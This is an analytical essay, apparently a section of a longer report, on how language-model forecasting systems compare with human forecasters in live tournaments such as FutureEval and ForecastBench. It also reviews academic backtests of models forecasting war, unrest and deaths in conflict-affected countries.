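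The trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, about what a constant forecast of 15% would have scored. Untrained people working alone scored 1.31, slightly better. Training had taught people to trust the base rate and to lower their forecasts as time ran out, which works in the many cases where nothing happens. The worse score on this one question does not show that the trained teams were wrong, because even a perfectly calibrated forecast of 20% scores 1.28 when the event happens.

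The same difficulty affects any average score for rare events. Tetlock and Mellers point out that the Brier score treats missing an event and overpredicting one as equally bad, although governments do not. They write that an analyst who was wrong only once but "missed World War III" should not expect public acclaim.

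## How have language-model forecasters done in live tests?

A language-model forecaster uses a large language model, often with news search, to estimate the probabilities of future events. In principle, it can follow the news as closely as the ACE volunteers did and still cover as many countries as a statistical system.

In 2024, users of Metaculus, a website that scores people's forecasts of public events, gave a 19% chance that a bot would beat a team of the site's best human forecasters within a year, but no bot did (*Will the winning bot in any Quarterly AI Benchmarking tournament*, 2024).

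### From a question to a probability

The simplest bots follow a few fixed steps. In early 2026 Metaculus ran 65 of them, with the same instructions but different language models or search services. A program searches the news, then gives the model the question, the rules for deciding the answer, the date and a summary of the news. Before giving a probability, the model writes down how much time is left, what the answer will be if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes. The program repeats this five times and submits a combination of the five probabilities.

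The instructions also include the advice that good forecasters lean towards the status quo, because the world changes slowly most of the time. The no-change model is based on the same idea.

Stronger bots do more research and more arithmetic. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 contest, runs several searches at once and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question. The forecasting company Preseen often has its system describe several scenarios and give each a probability. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that for one question the system read election results in Amharic from PDFs published by Ethiopia's election board. Few human volunteers could do that, and the ability would help with countries that get little coverage in the English-language press.

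Most prize winners also correct their final probabilities for calibration errors, much as the Good Judgment Project's algorithm did, and keep them from getting too close to 0 or 100%. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), the choice of language model mattered most, and good software around the model improved forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models. Prize winners used an average of 1.7 separate sources of research, compared with 1.0 for the others, although better developers may simply be more thorough.

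### Bots against professionals

Metaculus has run contests between bots and people since 2024, now under the name FutureEval. In the spring 2026 round, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions. A new question opened every two hours and closed 90 minutes later. Metaculus chose ten professional forecasters for their past accuracy, and they answered 99 of the same questions, with three days for each.

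The professionals had three days to answer, and the bots answered in the last 90 minutes of that period. The bots may therefore have had slightly fresher news than a professional who answered on the first day and did not update the forecast. The professionals could see and discuss each other's forecasts, which the bots could not see.

Metaculus ranks individual forecasters by their peer score, which compares each forecaster with everyone else on the same question. An average forecaster scores zero, and picking easy questions brings no advantage. To compare two teams, it takes the median forecast of each and calculates a head-to-head score. On a yes/no question, this is:

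score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

Suppose the professionals forecast an 80% chance of an event and the bots forecast 70%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7/0.8), or −13. If it does not, they score 100 × ln(0.3/0.2), or +41. If the true chance was 80%, the bots would average −2.6 on such questions.

| Round | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
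|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| May–August 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

The last row comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and its interval is calculated from Wilson's p-value of 0.935. In spring 2025, the gap between the bots and the professionals was about the same as if the bots had forecast 50% whenever the professionals correctly forecast 80%. In summer 2026, it was the same as if the bots had forecast 77%.

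This was a very large improvement in one year. As late as May 2026, Metaculus wrote that all outside claims of bots matching the best humans rested on backtests, where leaks usually occur. In the two live rounds of 2026, the bots scored about the same as the professionals. With only about a hundred questions, though, the real difference in score could be up to six points in either direction. If the bots were six points worse, that would be like forecasting about 63% when the professionals correctly forecast 80%.

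The ten bots on the team also had an advantage because Metaculus chose them for scoring best on questions from the same season that the professionals did not answer. This is a fair way to measure those ten bots, since Metaculus chose and scored them on different questions, but nobody could have named all ten before the season began. A team of all 274 bots in the summer round, which required no selection, scored −12.08.

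Individual professionals still have an edge over bots. In the spring round, nine of the ten beat every bot. In the summer round, four of them did, and professionals took six of the top ten places.

The results also varied by question type. In spring 2026 the bots beat the professionals by 3.5 points on questions that asked for a number, such as the price of petrol. They did worse by 2.5 points on yes/no questions, the form most questions about political crises take, and by 5.0 points on multiple-choice questions. Metaculus warns against reading much into these figures, since there were only nine multiple-choice questions. The pattern is still plausible, because machines probably had the same advantage on oil production in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition.

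Some of the bots' advantage on numerical questions may not have come from skill. Several developers noticed that when an answer had to be a whole number, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver, their bots could put all their probability on whole numbers. Human forecasters could not, because they draw their distributions on a screen. Metaculus changed such questions to a fairer format when it found them.

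These scores compare forecasters only with each other, so they do not show how far either team would beat a forecast of no change. That comparison would be useful because 67% of the yes/no questions in the spring round ended in "no". Metaculus's own bots, which each use a single set of instructions, are the closest thing to a simple baseline. The best of them came second out of 96 in spring 2025 but only 18th out of 173 a year later, so elaborate systems have begun to outperform them.

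### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a separate, open contest that ranks people and bots on the same leaderboard. AI systems took the top two places in September 2026, and AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that no AI had won before. Mantic, a British company's system, had come eighth in summer 2025, and Preseen had come third out of more than 1,200 entrants in spring 2026.

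Rankings like these can be misleading. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup, in the top 7%. But the bot was also 37th among the 51 entrants who had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, so most of the people it beat had answered only some of them. The Cup adds up points across questions, which rewards entrants who answer all of them, as bots reliably do.

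The margins at the top are also small. On 20 August the leading bot, laertes, had 661 points and the human in second place had 621. In FutureEval's spring round, the 95% interval around the best professional's total was about 640 points either way. The uncertainty about who is ahead is smaller than that, because forecasters who answer the same questions share some of their luck, but a 40-point lead is still weak evidence that one forecaster is better than another. De Neufville thinks Cup results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests, although he thinks nobody can easily dismiss AI forecasters any more.

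He has changed his mind since 2025, when he wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with superforecasters. About half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Software writes the other half from regularly updated datasets, such as share prices, economic statistics and ACLED's records of political violence. It is a live test because it keeps adding new questions and scores each forecast once the answer is known.

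In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the superforecasters' median forecast still ranked first, but that the uncertainty around its score overlapped with that of the best AI systems. "Parity" here means that the scores were not precise enough to show which was better.

The superforecasters in this comparison answered their questions in July 2024, and the newest AI systems have answered later ones. Any comparison between them therefore depends on a statistical adjustment for how hard each set of questions was. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

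Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, raises this objection in *Not So Fast*. It adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024, although teamwork had made forecasters more accurate in ACE. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but both points describe the test accurately. It also cites Metaculus's finding that professionals beat bots "by a large margin" in every round, which was true of the rounds up to mid-2025 but out of date by the end of that summer.

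For the market half of the questions, forecasters receive the current market price with each question, so copying it is an obvious baseline. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard as of 11 August with this baseline. Among those with enough finished market questions to test, 442 scored worse than the market price, and none beat it after correcting for the number of tests. Without that correction, if all 527 were exactly as good as the market, about 26 would appear to beat it by luck at the usual 5% threshold.

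An AI system called Cassi and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the market price. So on these questions, parity between the best people and the best machines largely means that both did about as well as someone who copied the price. This is a respectable result, because market prices reflect the judgment of many traders. But it is little evidence of how either would do on countries that no market covers, which include most of those on an instability watch list.

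The questions from datasets have no market price to copy, so they are a better test of independent skill. Those based on ACLED's data typically ask whether a country will have more events of a given type, such as riots, in a 30-day period than its average over the past year. Conflictology would make a good baseline here too. If a country had riots in only three of the past twelve months, with 5, 12 and 40 of them, the monthly average is 4.75 and Conflictology would give a 25% chance of exceeding it. Violence tends to come in bursts, so most months are below average, and a forecaster can do well by giving low probabilities. The claim of parity rests on an overall score that mixes these questions with ones about share prices and interest rates. Scoring them separately and comparing the result with Conflictology's would show whether the language models improve on this baseline.

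Scott Alexander, a blogger who follows forecasting, wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, citing ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup. He estimated that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind the specialised systems. The evidence supports "equals" better than "beats", since the humans were still slightly ahead on both FutureEval and ForecastBench.

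### Forecasts about American democracy

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor democracy in the United States, has compared AI forecasters with experts on purely political questions. In December 2025 it launched 39 questions on Metaculus about threats to American democracy, each covering two periods, 2025–2026 and 2027–2028. The group's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) compares forecasts from three AI systems (Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch), the Metaculus crowd and, on six of the questions, a survey of 568 political scientists. Because the experts had been too pessimistic in the past, Bright Line Watch lowered their probabilities to match their record.

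The forecasters agreed on most of the six questions. All of them gave a chance of between 4% and 11% that the president would suspend habeas corpus (the right to challenge detention in court) in 2027–2028. They gave a chance of between 46% and 61% that the Justice Department would announce an investigation or prosecution of a leading opponent in that period. Their biggest disagreement about 2026 was over whether two or more losing candidates in close races for governor or senator would refuse to concede. The AI systems put the chance of this at 26% to 42%, the crowd at 17% and the adjusted experts at 14%.

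By August 2026, 11 of the 37 events that Bright Line Watch was still tracking for 2025–2026 had happened, four of them before the questions opened. Of the other seven, the crowd had rated five as the most likely events on the list and two as unlikely. The AI systems did much better than the crowd on those two, which are at the top of this table. The table also includes four events that at least one AI system rated much more likely than the crowd did.

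| Event in 2025–2026 | Crowd | Mantic | Preseen | FutureSearch | Happened by August? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior military leader joins a campaign or takes a civilian post | 7% | 24% | 100% | 99% | Yes |
| $100 million benefit to a firm after a $1 million payment to a group linked to the president | 13% | 31% | 97% | 92% | Yes |
| A state loses its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics | 3% | 5% | 98% | 61% | No |
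| Investigation or prosecution of a leading opponent | 45% | 41% | 84% | 89% | No |
| Administration alters or delays a major economic statistic | 25% | 14% | 38% | 85% | No |
| Official tells law enforcement to ignore a court order | 19% | 8% | 67% | 14% | No |
| Average Brier score if the last four do not happen | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.32 | |

The AI systems succeeded in the first two rows by finding events that had already happened, not by forecasting in the usual sense. Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, had filed on 20 January to run for Congress, less than six months after leaving active duty. Preseen and FutureSearch found this and concluded that it met the terms of the question, which nobody at Metaculus had noticed. Metaculus then settled the question as "yes". FutureSearch did the same for the second question by finding a government contract with the GEO Group, a private prison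 company that had donated to a group supporting the president. Like EMBERS, which found announcements of marches, the AI systems searched public information more thoroughly than people had.

This is useful, but it can go wrong. Preseen gave a 98% chance that a state had lost its law protecting critics from lawsuits, because it counted an existing case as meeting the terms, but Bright Line Watch found the evidence insufficient to settle the question. If none of the last four events happens by the end of 2026, only Mantic will have a better average score on these six questions than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. These are the questions where different readings of the rules could change the systems' scores most, so they are not a fair sample of any system's skill.

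The forecasts were also made on different dates. According to Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), Mantic made its forecasts on 16 June, Preseen and FutureSearch made theirs in July, and the crowd's date from 11 August. Mantic therefore had up to eight weeks less news than the crowd, and the crowd was forecasting over a shorter period.

The AI systems and the crowd agree much more about 2027–2028, where there are no past events to dispute. The correlation between the crowd's forecasts and the median AI forecast is 0.88, compared with 0.30 for 2025–2026. Much of this agreement comes from events that have already happened once, such as mass pardons of the president's allies, which both expect to happen again. For events that had not yet happened, the correlation is 0.65. Simply predicting that 2025–2026 will repeat itself would produce much of the same agreement,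 so it would be a natural baseline once the outcomes are known.

One forecast can be tested against a clear no-change baseline much sooner. Bright Line Watch's experts rated American democracy at 60 out of 100 in July 2026. The Metaculus crowd expected a rating of 51 by the end of the year, while the AI systems Mantic and FutureSearch both expected 56. If the rating stays close to 60, the AI systems will beat the crowd but lose to a forecast of no change.

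Bright Line Watch also asked what would follow if an event occurred, for example whether an investigation of a leading opponent would lead to charges. The experts, Preseen and FutureSearch gave similar answers, and they put the chance that an investigation would occur and lead to charges at 39%, 34% and 36% respectively. But in one explanation, FutureSearch's system did not assume that the event had occurred, although the question required it. Some of the people may have made the same mistake. Alexander lists "if this, then what?" questions among the main things that researchers have yet to test properly. Such questions matter for early warning, because a ministry wants to know what a coup would lead to as well as how likely it is.

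### Few questions about coups, wars and unrest

These tests cover politics, but very few of their questions are about the kinds of crisis that instability systems forecast. FutureEval draws on 17 subject categories, and only four (politics, geopolitics, elections and nuclear risks) are likely to contain such crises. The spring report's six example questions are about Tesla's deliveries, a share listing by OpenAI, Anthropic's standing with the US government, petrol prices, global temperatures and Airbus's deliveries. Metaculus does not publish separate scores for each subject. If we guess that five of the 99 questions the professionals answered concerned coups, new wars or the fall of a leader, the 95% interval for a score on those five would extend about 16 points either way.

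Even a much larger set of such questions could fail to reveal a serious weakness. Suppose the true chance of a coup is 2% and a bot says 1%. On average, it would score only 0.4 points per question lower than a forecaster who said 2%, which is close to the summer gap between the bots and the professionals. A bot could underestimate the risk of every rare crisis by half and still look as good as the best humans on the leaderboard.

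Bright Line Watch's 39 questions are all political, but they concern the erosion of a democracy more than its collapse. Its report describes about 25 of them, and none of those is about a coup, a war or a leader losing power. The closest is whether private attackers will murder, or try to murder, at least two American judges or legislators in 2027–2028, as happened in 2025–2026. The crowd gave this a 79% chance, FutureSearch 87%, Mantic 50% and Preseen 27%. The three AI systems disagreed more on this question than on almost any other for which Bright Line Watch gives all three figures.

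## What has been shown of language models on conflict and unrest in particular?

The forecasting tournaments had few questions about coups, wars or mass protests, so most of the evidence comes from a handful of academic studies. Nearly all of these are backtests, which is a bigger problem for language models than for statistical models because a language model's training data may include accounts of the events it is supposed to forecast.

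### How the answers leak

A language model whose training text runs to October 2023 has been trained on reports of the war that broke out in Sudan that April. If a researcher tells the model that it is March 2023 and asks whether a war will begin in Sudan within a month, its answer may draw on those reports. Telling it to ignore them does not reliably prevent this, according to experiments that Li, Li and Zhou (2026) cite in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*.

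*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) defines the size of this leak as the difference in error between a model and an identical one that never saw the leaked text. Developers rarely train that second model, so researchers have to estimate the difference. They can compare a model's error on questions that resolved before its training cutoff, when its knowledge is supposed to end, with its error on questions that resolved afterward. But a model's legitimate knowledge also varies with distance from the cutoff, and one set of questions may be harder. The paper therefore uses human forecasts from the time as a measure of difficulty.

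A model's stated training cutoff is not a firm limit on its training data. Developers publish it to tell users when answers become unreliable, and it may cover only the main stage of training, with newer material added later. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. The model could not identify a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They concede that this could have been a good guess, because the press was already discussing a visit in October.

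The model's release date is the only strict limit on its training data. Even after release, it can get information about recent events from a developer's hidden instructions or a search engine. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated training cutoff.

Web search can also leak information from after the forecast date. Search engines can restrict results by date, but outlets update pages without changing the date, and the ranking reflects what people later found important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, a year before the pandemic made it famous. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) used four separate defences against such leaks, but an audit still found later information in 1.5% of the search results that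 got through. If the leaks are spread evenly, a forecast that draws on 30 results has about a 36% chance of including at least one with later information, though not necessarily the answer.

One backtest collected questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" That question could not have resolved as "no" by then, so a model could infer from its inclusion in a backtest that the answer was "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another.

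Questions written from old news have a similar flaw, because newspapers report what happened and seldom what did not. One such dataset asks whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. A conflict dataset built from headlines would likewise include the coups that happened but few of the months when a country might have had a coup and didn't. Three of the four main studies of conflict avoid this by asking the same question about every country every month.

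### The same answer every month

Poli Nemkova, a computer scientist at the University of North Texas, worked on those three. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and Llama-2 on Ethiopia, Sudan, Somalia, Israel and Iran from 2020 to 2024. For each month, the models predicted one of four labels (escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict or peace) and estimated the number of deaths. They did so both from their training alone and with a summary of the previous three months' news and weekly death counts.

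The researchers also converted each death estimate into one of four labels. GPT-4's estimates without news gave the right label in 83% of months in Somalia and 75% in Iran, but they apparently gave the same label every month within each country. In Iran, its average recall across the four labels was exactly 25%, which is the result of always choosing one label, with 100% recall on that label and zero on the other three. The figures for the other countries have the same pattern. The researchers took GPT-4's accuracy as a sign that it had learned useful general patterns, but the 83% is apparently just how often a single label was right in Somalia.

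Adding news had mixed effects. GPT-4's average error fell from 176 deaths a month to 97 in Iran, rose from 326 to 363 in Somalia and barely changed in Sudan. The paper also reports a large improvement in Israel, but its figures there for GPT-4 with news match those for Llama-2 without news to the fourth decimal place, so at least one of those columns is probably a copying error.

This was a backtest, mostly on months before the training cutoff. The paper's link for GPT-4 leads to GPT-4o, and if that was the model tested, about three-quarters of the months came before its stated cutoff. The models did badly even though their training data could have included the answers, so training on text about a war evidently doesn't ensure that a model can reproduce the number of deaths in a given month. Nemkova and colleagues compared the two models with each other, but not with a no-change model.

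### Twenty-two countries and simple baselines

Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, did include baselines. The task was to forecast whether deaths in a country over the next 30 days would exceed 130% of their recent level. The test had 660 cases, 30 months for each of 22 countries, and deaths rose that much in 132 of them. Nemkova scored the forecasts with F1, which combines precision and recall:

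F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A forecaster that warned every time would have 100% recall and 20% precision, giving an F1 of 0.33. The table shows scores for the whole test, with precision and recall calculated from the paper's figures for groups of countries.

| Forecaster | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn every time | 20% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Warn if deaths rose in the past two weeks | 29% | 33% | 0.31 |
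| Logistic regression on recent violence | 30% | 59% | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.3, country and date only | 24% | 83% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o, country and date only | 25% | 52% | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.3 with event counts | 21% | 32% | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o with event counts | 16% | 18% | 0.17 |

The logistic regression beat both language models, although it used only eleven numbers and categories describing the past 30 days of violence and was not given the countries' names. GPT-4o did worst when it was given event counts for three earlier months. Its warnings were then right less often than warnings issued at random.

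The language models lacked some of the data the regression used, so Nemkova is not quite right to argue that they had all of its information, as well as knowledge of the world, and failed to use it. In the first version of the test, they had only a country and a date. A model that has no information about a particular month can do no better than give each country a fixed forecast. In the second version, they had monthly counts of violent events, but only from before the 30 days that the regression used, and they had no death counts, although they had to forecast deaths. The test shows that a language model without current data is a poor substitute for a simple statistical model with it, but a fair comparison would give both the same data.

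Nemkova's test was a backtest almost entirely on cases from after the models' training cutoffs. The 660 cases cover roughly September 2023 to February 2026, and the stated cutoffs are October 2023 for GPT-4o and December 2023 for Llama-3.3. Nemkova did not separate the results from before and after the cutoffs, but any leak of outcomes into the training data would have made the language models look better than they were.

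### Well-reported and poorly reported wars

Nemkova's main claim links the models' forecasts to media coverage. In the 22 countries, the number of English-language articles per violent event ranged from 0.29 in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel. In the seven countries with the least coverage per event, including Myanmar, Yemen, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of Congo, Llama forecast a rise in deaths in all 210 cases. In the four with the most (Israel, Belarus, Iran and Poland), GPT-4o missed all five rises, including the one in Israel in October 2023. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting, and that people in neglected wars are served worse as a result.

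The evidence is much stronger for the sorting than for the link to coverage. The country figures show that Llama also warned every month in Israel, which had the most coverage, and in Ukraine, Sudan, Haiti, Mali and Palestine. Whether Llama treated a country as a war zone seems to have mattered more than how much coverage the country had. Two of the four countries with the most coverage, Belarus and Poland, had no rises, so GPT-4o was right to give no warnings there.

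Articles per event is also an odd measure of a model's knowledge. Ukraine had 1.1 million articles, more than any other country in the study, but it counts as moderately covered because it also had about 267,000 violent events. When the models were given event counts, GPT-4o's best F1 score was in Myanmar, the country with the least coverage, and Llama's two best were in Burkina Faso and the Central African Republic. This is the opposite of what the coverage explanation predicts. It doesn't prove that coverage is irrelevant, because Myanmar had only three rises in the test.

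A gap in knowledge is still likely, because developers train these models mostly on web text, where English dominates. Testing for it would require questions whose answers depend on details, such as which militia controls a road, in countries with similar levels of violence but very different amounts of coverage.

### Asking a model to think again

Nemkova and Indukuri (2026), in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, gave the models much more information. For 310 cases in Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, from late 2023 to early 2026, Llama-3.3 received 60 days of conflict statistics, economic indicators, news topics and the forecasts of two machine-learning models. It then forecast whether deaths over the next 14 days would exceed 130% of their recent level, which happened in 21% of cases. This was also a backtest, and almost all the cases came after the model's training cutoff.

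The researchers tested which ways of reviewing a forecast help. In one version, the model answered once. In others, it reviewed its forecast, with or without a list of questions to guide it. In the most elaborate version, it named its type of uncertainty, and a fixed rule gave it a matching instruction, such as comparing the sources one by one if they conflicted.

| Version | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
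| One answer | 39% | 0.28 |
| General review | 51% | 0.30 |
| Instruction chosen at random | 59% | 0.34 |
| Instruction matched to the uncertainty | 68% | 0.38 |

Nemkova and Indukuri compared the versions only with one another, which makes the matched instructions look like a clear improvement. Rises occurred in 21% of cases, so a forecaster that warned every time would have an F1 of 0.35. Only the most elaborate version scored higher, and its 95% interval of 0.32 to 0.44 includes 0.35. The gains in recall mostly reflect the model warning more often.

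The probabilities are even more discouraging, because they were no more useful than giving all 310 cases the base rate of 21%. That would produce a Brier score of 0.21 × 0.79, or 0.166, and every version scored 0.165 or 0.166 after the researchers corrected its probabilities for calibration. This was despite the prompt including the forecasts of two other models, which it would have been informative to score alone.

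GPT-4o caught one of 65 rises when it answered once. Its best version had an F1 of 0.345, about what warning every time would get. The improvement in Llama's forecasts did not carry over to 12 other countries, where the matched instructions scored 0.28 and a general review scored 0.29.

### A war after the cutoff

All these tests used models that are now well out of date. Li and colleagues tested newer ones (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5) on the Middle East war that began in late February 2026, after all five models' training cutoffs. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, gave the models news articles published before each one, and asked 42 questions, such as whether Iran would try to disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. They counted an event as having happened if it occurred by mid-March, when they wrote the paper.

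The models' probabilities differed from the outcome by an average of 28 percentage points, which the paper reports as a score of 0.72 out of 1. They did best on the economic effects of the war (0.79) and worst on its spread to other countries and on politics inside Iran (both 0.67). This is plausible, since oil prices react to a blocked strait more predictably than a new leader reacts to an invasion.

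The score is hard to interpret because it rewards overconfidence. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% can expect to score 0.58, and one who says 100% can expect 0.70. A forecaster who said 100% to all 42 questions would score the share of them that came true. The researchers compared the models with each other but not with a simple rule like always saying 100%, and they present the scores as secondary to their reading of the models' reasoning.

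Hindsight also influenced the questions. To help choose the 11 moments, the researchers asked five people in the region which events they remembered most vividly, which favored things that happened over things that could have happened but didn't. Nearly anyone would have said yes to several of the questions, such as whether attacks on tankers could cause large swings in oil prices.

The news files may also have contained information from after the forecast date. Claude's published answer for 28 February discusses the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as Iran's supreme leader, which the paper's timeline dates to 3 March. This may be because outlets had updated their articles before the researchers downloaded them. Even a test on events after a model's training cutoff can therefore expose it to later information through the news it is given.

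The three questions about 27 February, the day before the strikes on Iran began, are the most relevant to early warning. Claude's answers gave little weight to the talks then under way in Geneva, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini rated it more likely that the United States would rely on diplomacy and sanctions. Claude scored 0.81 on these questions and GPT-5.4 0.63. Three questions about one war are too few to show which model is better at forecasting wars.

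### Models that only read the news

A language model can also supply inputs to a forecast made by another model. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti (2026), in *From Seasonality to Semantics*, forecast whether protesters would block any of six main roads in Bolivia from one to seven days ahead. Small language models turned each day's headlines into numbers, and a statistical model combined these with weekly and yearly patterns in past roadblocks. The language models date from around 2021, so they cannot have memorised most of the test period, which ran from August 2021 to June 2026.

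In this backtest, the combined system had an AUC of 0.68 for the next day and a Brier score of 0.220, against 0.247 for the seasonal pattern alone. Roadblocks happened on about 40% of days, so a constant forecast of 40% would have scored about 0.24. With news, the system scored about 8% better than that constant forecast, while the seasonal pattern alone scored slightly worse. More than 90% of the headlines did not name the road, so the system forecasts only for the country as a whole, which gives limited help to a lorry driver choosing a route.

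Mistakes in reading the news carry over into forecasts built on it. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) tested how well four small general-purpose models sorted reports of violence in Nigeria and Cameroon into six types. The models got 65–79% right in Nigeria and 62–70% in Cameroon. One of them, Gemma, labelled 18% of battles between armed groups as attacks on civilians but never labelled an attack on civilians as a battle. Adding a phrase that cast one side as illegitimate changed the models' answers in up to two-thirds of the Cameroonian cases.

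Two models trained on 81,104 African events from ACLED's records were right 94–97% of the time. But in Nigeria, they labeled violence by state forces as legitimate combat more often than similar violence by other groups. A forecasting system that relied on them could understate the danger an army poses to civilians.

### No live record from a warning organisation

No conflict-warning organisation appears to have published live forecasts of war or unrest from a language-model system with scores. The closest equivalent is ForecastBench, which includes some live questions based on ACLED's data.

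Those questions are easier than they sound. Murphy examined 40 of them from late 2025. Half asked whether violence, such as deaths in Finland, would exceed ten times its usual level, and the answer was always "no". The other 20 asked whether there would be any increase, and the answer was "yes" for five. Answering "no" to all 40 would give a Brier score of 0.125, and giving the second half a 25% chance would lower it to 0.094. A language model has to score below 0.094 to show that it knows anything about the countries concerned. In a backtest after the models' cutoff, Murphy's own system had to rely on web searches for these questions because access to ACLED's database requires special permission.

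ACLED already has what a proper live test of language models would need. According to its *CAST methodology*, ACLED updates its event forecasts every week for the next six four-week periods and publishes accuracy figures for past forecasts. A language-model system could forecast the same numbers on the same dates and be compared with CAST and a no-change model.

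## Which lessons of the earlier record apply to language models?

Several forecasting systems performed much better in backtests than in use, and sceptics can argue from this that language models will disappoint too. In a backtest, the Atrocity Forecasting Project's model caught 10 of 11 onsets of genocide or politicide. Goldsmith and Butcher (2017) later compared the project's published forecasts with what had happened since and found that they had caught only 33–50% of onsets. Shorter lists of at-risk countries probably explain some of the drop, because false alarms also fell, from about a fifth of the cases without an onset to about a tenth. The AUC of the published forecasts was still 0.81 to 0.96.

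The earlier record is a reason to doubt language models only if whatever made the earlier systems perform poorly also affects these models. Sceptics' predictions about language models have often been wrong. One sceptic, de Neufville, changed his mind partly because the models had begun to solve open problems in mathematics.

### Late data, fixed variables and ageing

The clearest advantage of language models is that they can use more recent data. *Early Warning for the Prevention of Genocide and Mass Atrocities* (Woocher, 2007) reviewed the leading statistical model of genocide risk, built by the political scientist Barbara Harff. Her February 2005 watch list used trade figures from 2002 and other data from 2003. The model forecast one year ahead, so the forecast period had already ended. Her January 2004 list named southerners and the Nuba as possible victims in Sudan but not the people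 of Darfur, where fighting had begun early in 2003. A language model with news search could have picked up the fighting in Darfur as soon as the press reported it.

Fixed variables are also less of a problem for language models. Two of Harff's six risk factors recorded a country's past and three described its regime, so her model could barely respond to events. A language model can consider events that no dataset has a column for, such as a court ruling that removes a prime minister, but it needs current information to do so. In Nemkova's tests, GPT-4 without news apparently gave a country the same label every month.

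The Task Force's global model, which used four variables, became less accurate as the world changed. Developers replace language models too often for any one of them to lose that much accuracy in this way, but each new model starts without a record in live tests.

### Leakage, baselines and ground truth

Leakage is a worse problem for language models than for statistical ones. The usual check for it compares a model's scores on older and newer questions. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* applied this check to five leading models, using only ForecastBench questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, so none of them could have memorised an answer. Four still failed the check by scoring significantly better on the older questions, because they had more information about the period near their cutoff. Adding more backtest questions cannot separate this effect from leakage. Researchers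 need outside information, such as a comparable model that was not trained on data from the period in question.

The same paper offers a formula for how much leakage flatters a model:

improvement in Brier score = honest Brier score × w(2 − w)

Here w is how far the leaked information pulls the forecast towards the true outcome, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). With w = 0.5, the model gets 75% of the benefit of full memorisation. The honest Brier score is large only when the outcome was a surprise, so the gains come mostly from unexpected events that the press covered heavily, including many coups and new wars.

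Researchers choose the baselines, so using language models does not fix weak ones. A language model could score well just by reading that a war is under way, much like a no-change model or the model in VoxEU's *Why we fail to prevent civil wars* that forecasts civil war from civil war.

People also still disagree about what happened. Woocher notes, for example, that scholars have never settled how to define genocide. Language models add a new source of error when they are used to decide the answers to forecasting questions. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for one such method. Even at 1%, a year of coup forecasts for 160 countries would have one or two wrong answers, when only about five coups actually occur.

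Closed records are less of a problem than they were with ICEWS. ForecastBench publishes live scores even for systems whose methods are secret. But it accepts anonymous entries, so a company could enter several systems and attach its name only to the best one.

### How far the live results carry over

Language models have other advantages besides access to fresh news. They can answer any question that can be put into words, and in the 2026 rounds of FutureEval the best bots were about level with professionals. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that 17 systems ranked above superforecasters on an early leaderboard of questions drawn from datasets. The institute thinks such questions may suit language models because they involve looking up data and working out base rates. Making a country risk list involves much the same work.

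One reply is that these tests have short horizons. A new system can enter ForecastBench's early leaderboard about ten days after its developer submits it, and the main one after 50 days. Success over a few weeks is weak evidence that a system can warn early enough for prevention, because fresh news helps much less with such early warnings.

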